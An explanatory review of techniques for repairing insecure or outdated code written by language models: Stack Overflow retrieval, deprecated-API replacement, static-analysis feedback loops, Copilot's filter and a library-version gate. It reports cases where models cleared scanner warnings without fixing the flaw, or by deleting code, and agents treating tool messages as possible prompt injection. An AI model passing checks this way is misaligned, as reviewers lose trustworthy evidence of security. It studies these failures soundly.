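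The collection comes from a September 2024 copy of Stack Overflow. It contains 43,338 Python answers and 2,000 C answers, each with at least one comment that uses a word such as "vulnerable", "CVE" or "deprecated". A search method called BM25 ranks the answers by the words their code shares with the generated code. Rare words count for more, so a match on `shell=True` raises an answer's rank more than a match on `return`. The model then receives its own code with the best-matching answers and their comments, and either revises the code or leaves it unchanged.

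In one example, a web program runs a command that a visitor sends. A retrieved comment warned against `shell=True`, and the model changed the call, shown here in simplified form:

```python
subprocess.call(command, shell=True)     # before
subprocess.call(shlex.split(command))    # after
```

CodeQL no longer flagged the code, but the code still runs any program the visitor names, so an attacker could use it to read or delete files. In a similar case, the model fixed the flaw by allowing only commands from a fixed list.

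Mukherjee and Hellendoorn used GPT-4o mini to revise three sets of programs written by language models. SALLM and LLMSecEval consist of security-sensitive tasks, and LMSys comes from real conversations with chatbots. The table shows the share of CodeQL warnings that disappeared after revision. The number of flagged programs is calculated from the published percentages.

| Test set | Flagged programs | Asked to review the code | Also told the CWE number | SOSecure |
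|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM, Python | 53 | 49.1% | 58.5% | 71.7% |
| LLMSecEval, Python | 23 | 56.5% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LLMSecEval, C | 15 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| LMSys, Python | 240 | 37.5% | 45.8% | 96.7% |

CodeQL found no new weaknesses in the code that SOSecure revised. When the model received only the CWE number, it introduced new weaknesses in 7.7% of the Python programs from LLMSecEval.

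The result for LMSys looks the strongest but depends mostly on one type of weakness. Code injection accounts for 188 of the 240 programs. A recurring case was a web server left in debug mode, which the model fixed by changing `debug=True` to `debug=False`. SOSecure fixed all 188, while the model fixed only 66 when told the CWE number. On the other 52 programs, each method fixed 44. SOSecure still has a practical advantage because nobody has to identify the weakness first. It did less well on path traversal, fixing 5 of 12 cases across the four sets, though a plain request for review fixed only one.

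*Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026) reports the same main fix rates as the first paper, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds a comparison in which the model revised the LMSys programs without retrieved text and fixed 41.2%. To check whether the revised code still worked, the researchers read ten programs from each set and found none broken. That is a small sample, and Dai and colleagues found that other security methods often passed static analysis by removing the risky code.

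One retrieved discussion adds about 530 tokens to the prompt. Results on LMSys improved with up to three discussions and declined slightly beyond five.

### When the retrieved advice is old

Stack Overflow's comments can help correct the kind of code that its answers spread, although comments become outdated too. StarCoder2's training data left these comments out, but SOSecure supplies them to a model when code is generated.

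In one failed repair, the program opened a TLS connection without ruling out old versions of the protocol. The retrieved comment explained that many servers had disabled the insecure SSLv3, and it recommended TLSv1, which is now also insecure. The revised program still allowed TLSv1. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn blame the outdated comment, but the relevant lines were the same before and after the revision, so the comment did not cause the fault.

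A model can also improve on poor advice. In another discussion, a commenter warned against `eval`, which runs text as code, and the answer's author replaced it with `pickle`, which can run commands hidden in the data it loads. The generated program already used `pickle`. After reading the discussion, the model replaced `pickle` with JSON, a plain data format. It had not made this change when asked to review the code without the discussion.

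These examples don't show how often old advice does harm. Researchers could find out by comparing fix rates for recent and old comments. The 2026 version requires an upvote on the answer or one of its comments, but that does little to exclude old advice, which has had more time to collect votes. The problem may grow because people now post less on the forum, leaving fewer corrections to retrieve.

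### Replacing a deprecated function

A tool can correct deprecated functions by looking up their replacements in a list. Wang and colleagues, who measured how often models use deprecated functions, also built two tools that do this with the team's list of 145 pairs of old and new functions.

The first, REPLACEAPI, checks each line that the model completes for a deprecated function. If it finds one, it deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts the new name, and has the model continue from there. With the least-squares function from PyTorch, the steps would be:

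```python
x = torch.lstsq(b, A)           # the model's first attempt
x = torch.linalg.lstsq          # old name replaced, the rest deleted
x = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, b)    # the model writes the arguments
```

Because the new function takes its inputs in reverse order, just swapping the names would have produced a faulty call.

The second tool, INSERTPROMPT, adds a code comment with an instruction to use the new function, then has the model generate the line again. The table shows how often the model used the new function with each tool, and how often the whole line matched the original programmer's, ignoring the names of the variables that store the result.

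| Model | REPLACEAPI: new function | REPLACEAPI: same line | INSERTPROMPT: new function | INSERTPROMPT: same line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 88.2% | 38.8% | 66.1% | 23.3% |
| CodeGen 6B | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 99.6% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 90.9% | 42.2% | 85.3% | 29.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
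| GPT-3.5 | Not possible | Not possible | 97.2% | 20.5% |

INSERTPROMPT did worse because the model has to follow the comment, and the smallest models often did not. DeepSeek-Coder did well for its size, probably because its developers had trained that version to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues also used the same wording for every model. REPLACEAPI doesn't require the model to follow instructions, but the user must be able to control how the model continues a line, which OpenAI did not allow for GPT-3.5.

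REPLACEAPI sometimes fails because the model adds more text to the inserted name. After the tool inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, CodeGen 2B continued with `_meta_graph_def`, producing the name of a function that does not exist. The tool also leaves everything before the function's name unchanged. For example, the old least-squares function returned two results and the new one returns four, so a line that begins `solution, qr =` stops with an error even when the new call is correct.

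The figures for the new function therefore overstate how many lines would work, while the figures for identical lines probably understate it, because there can be several correct ways to write a call. Wang and colleagues did not run the code, and they tested only prompts from programs that already used the new function. A program written around the old function may need changes on other lines, which neither tool makes.

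### Warnings from static analysis

Insecure code rarely has a single correct replacement, so most security tools give the model a warning and have it write the repair. In the usual loop, the model writes a program, a static analysis tool checks it, and the model revises it until the warnings stop or the loop reaches a limit.

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o revise its code for 470 Python tasks over up to ten rounds, using feedback from Bandit, a security scanner, and Pylint, which checks general code quality. Bandit flagged 43% to 45% of the programs before the revisions, depending on the test run, and 13% to 15% afterward. About 5% of the proposed revisions added security flaws.

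Like Semgrep in the earlier filtering experiment, Bandit both guided the changes and measured the result, so the drop may exaggerate the gain in security. In one of the paper's examples, the tool flagged a query that inserted a table's name into an SQL command, and the model rewrote it:

```python
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"               # flagged
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))    # revised
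```

The revision resembles the safe customer lookup, but a question mark in SQL can stand only for a value, not a table name. The database rejects the command, so the function never works, but Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved. Their loop rejects a revision that breaks a working program, but it can accept a faulty one if the previous version also failed its tests. Fewer than half of the final programs passed their tests, up from about 37% at the start.

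Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) avoided this circular measurement in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They also tested Steering, a method that runs Semgrep after every line rather than on the finished program. If Semgrep raises a warning, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended repair to the prompt, and lets the model continue. If the same warning returns, the model starts writing the program again from the beginning.

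The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because static analysis tools flag typical solutions. A separate language model judged whether each program worked and was secure.

| Method | Working and secure | Working | Working, with no warnings | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 96.3% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
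| Repair loop with Bandit | 66.2% | 77.6% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| Model reviews its own code | 63.5% | 89.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Steering increased the share of programs that worked and triggered no Semgrep warnings by 47 percentage points, but it increased the share that worked and were judged secure by only 12. Relying on the warnings would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. Two experienced engineers who checked 50 of the programs agreed on only 33, and the judge agreed with each of them slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

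Having the model review its own code worked almost as well without any static analysis, but used about ten times as many tokens as Steering. Steering ran Semgrep after every line, which made DeepSeek take 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as it did without guidance, depending on the test set.

The kind of repair also mattered. Replacing Python's standard XML reader with a safer one is a small, local change, and the warning about it helped two of the three models overall. Removing `eval` often means redesigning the program. DeepSeek made 21 of 33 affected programs secure without breaking any, while the older Qwen2.5 72B made 2 of 63 secure and broke 23. Neither Qwen model tested produced significantly more working, secure code on any test set.

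More detailed feedback may help. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o expands CodeQL's brief warnings into explanations and suggested repairs. Lunghi and colleagues also tried inserting only Semgrep's message into the code as a comment. DeepSeek then produced working, secure programs for 45.7% of the RiskyPy tasks, a lower share than with no guidance. Steering's better result may come from its recommendations, but the two methods also differ in where they place the message and how much code they delete.

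### Limits of the rules

A feedback loop cannot correct a weakness that its checker does not report. On SecEvalPlus, another set of Python tasks, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the static tools flagged at most 5.6% of those failures.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two static analyzers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers checked each program for the weakness its task targeted and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL detected 34% of these cases and Semgrep 54%. GPT-4o had already criticised and revised its own code, which may have removed some of the easier cases. Still, with detection rates this low, the fix rates for SOSecure, which rely on CodeQL, provide little evidence about weaknesses that CodeQL misses.

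In one program, the check on a redirect address would accept `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to `evil.com`. Neither tool flagged the flaw, but the model found and fixed it when the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects. A general hint can therefore help where no rule applies, and a retrieved discussion could supply such a hint. Firouzi and Ghafari propose saving reviewers' corrections for this purpose but have not tested the idea.

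Models tend to act on false alarms, which developers often ignore. On BaxBench, the server tasks required each program to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep warned against the setting that allows this. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to put the task first, yet the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. DeepSeek's share of working, secure servers fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Filtering out warnings that conflict with the task would avoid this, but someone has to identify those warnings first.

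### GitHub's filter for Copilot

In early 2023, GitHub introduced a filter that checks Copilot's suggestions before the programmer sees them. The filter uses a language model to approximate a static analysis tool, so it can check unfinished fragments that an ordinary tool may be unable to process. It targets common mistakes, including passwords written into code, SQL injection and path traversal. If it detects one, Copilot blocks the suggestion and offers another.

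GitHub's announcement gives no figures for how many insecure suggestions the filter stops or how many safe ones it blocks. The independent test described earlier, in which the vulnerable share of Copilot's suggestions fell from 36% to 27%, can't isolate the filter's effect, because GitHub announced an upgraded model along with the filter. A proper test would run the same model on the same prompts with the filter on and off, which requires GitHub's cooperation.

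For code already in a repository, GitHub recommends scanning new commits and pull requests with CodeQL, and Copilot can suggest fixes for the problems the scans find.

### Blocking outdated library versions

A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, chooses which libraries a project uses. *YUL* tests a tool that checks those choices before they reach the project. The researchers ran each of two agents three times on 60 tasks, which covered six software ecosystems and did not mention any library. Claude Opus 5.5 requested an outdated library version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%).

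Most of these cases came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project. It has no command for adding the latest version of a component, and both agents used an outdated one in all 30 runs. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. "Outdated" here means any version that excludes the latest release, whether or not it has a known vulnerability, so these rates can't be compared with the library-version study's shares of answers with a known CVE.

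YUL runs whenever an agent is about to save a file that lists libraries or run a command that installs one. It looks up each library in the public registry for that ecosystem. If the agent requests NumPy 1.26.4 when the latest version is 2.5.4, YUL blocks the action and returns a message with the newer version number, and the agent tries again. YUL also blocks libraries that do not exist in the registry, which protects against attackers who publish malicious code under names that models often invent.

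With YUL installed, the agents switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs (93%) and 52 of 54 outdated DeepSeek runs (96%). In two of the Opus failures, YUL missed a library listed in an unusual format, so its guarantee covers only the formats it can read. In both DeepSeek failures, the agent treated the message as untrustworthy. DeepSeek treated YUL's advice as a possible prompt injection (manipulative text planted in a tool's output) in 11 runs, because the version numbers were newer than any in its training data. Opus never did this, probably because its coding tool's instructions say to treat such messages as coming from the user.

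The study does not report how much time or how many tokens YUL adds. Each correction takes at least one more attempt, and the agent may also have to adapt its code to the newer library. Always requiring the latest release causes a more serious problem with compatibility, because both agents sometimes chose an old version deliberately, for example when a project had to run on Java 7. Some developers also wait several days before adopting a release so that others can find faults or malicious code first. Blocking only versions with known CVEs would interfere less, but it would require a vulnerability database as well as the registry.

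### What each tool has to know

| Tool | What it needs in advance | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| SOSecure | A discussion of similar code that mentions the risk | Nobody discussed the flaw, or the advice is old |
| REPLACEAPI | A list that pairs old functions with new ones | The change affects other parts of the program |
| Static-analysis feedback | A rule that recognises the faulty pattern | No rule covers the flaw, or the task requires the flagged code |
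| Copilot's filter | A model that recognises insecure patterns | The pattern is unfamiliar or depends on the rest of the project |
| YUL | The latest version number and the format of the file | The project needs an older version |

YUL's information is the easiest to keep current, because registries record every new release. A list of deprecated functions takes more work. Wang and colleagues needed about three working days to compile theirs for eight Python libraries, and maintainers keep deprecating more functions. Security rules are even harder, because each rule must describe a mistake precisely enough to catch its variants without flagging safe code. Only 11 of the 225 Semgrep rules that Lunghi and colleagues used interrupted Steering.

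Forum discussions require no such preparation, and they can explain a risk that nobody has turned into a rule. But they help only if the retrieved discussion explains the risk in the code at hand. In one SOSecure test, a program hashed passwords with SHA-256, which, like MD5, is too fast for that purpose. The retrieved comment discussed encryption modes and padding, and the model improved those but kept the weak hash.
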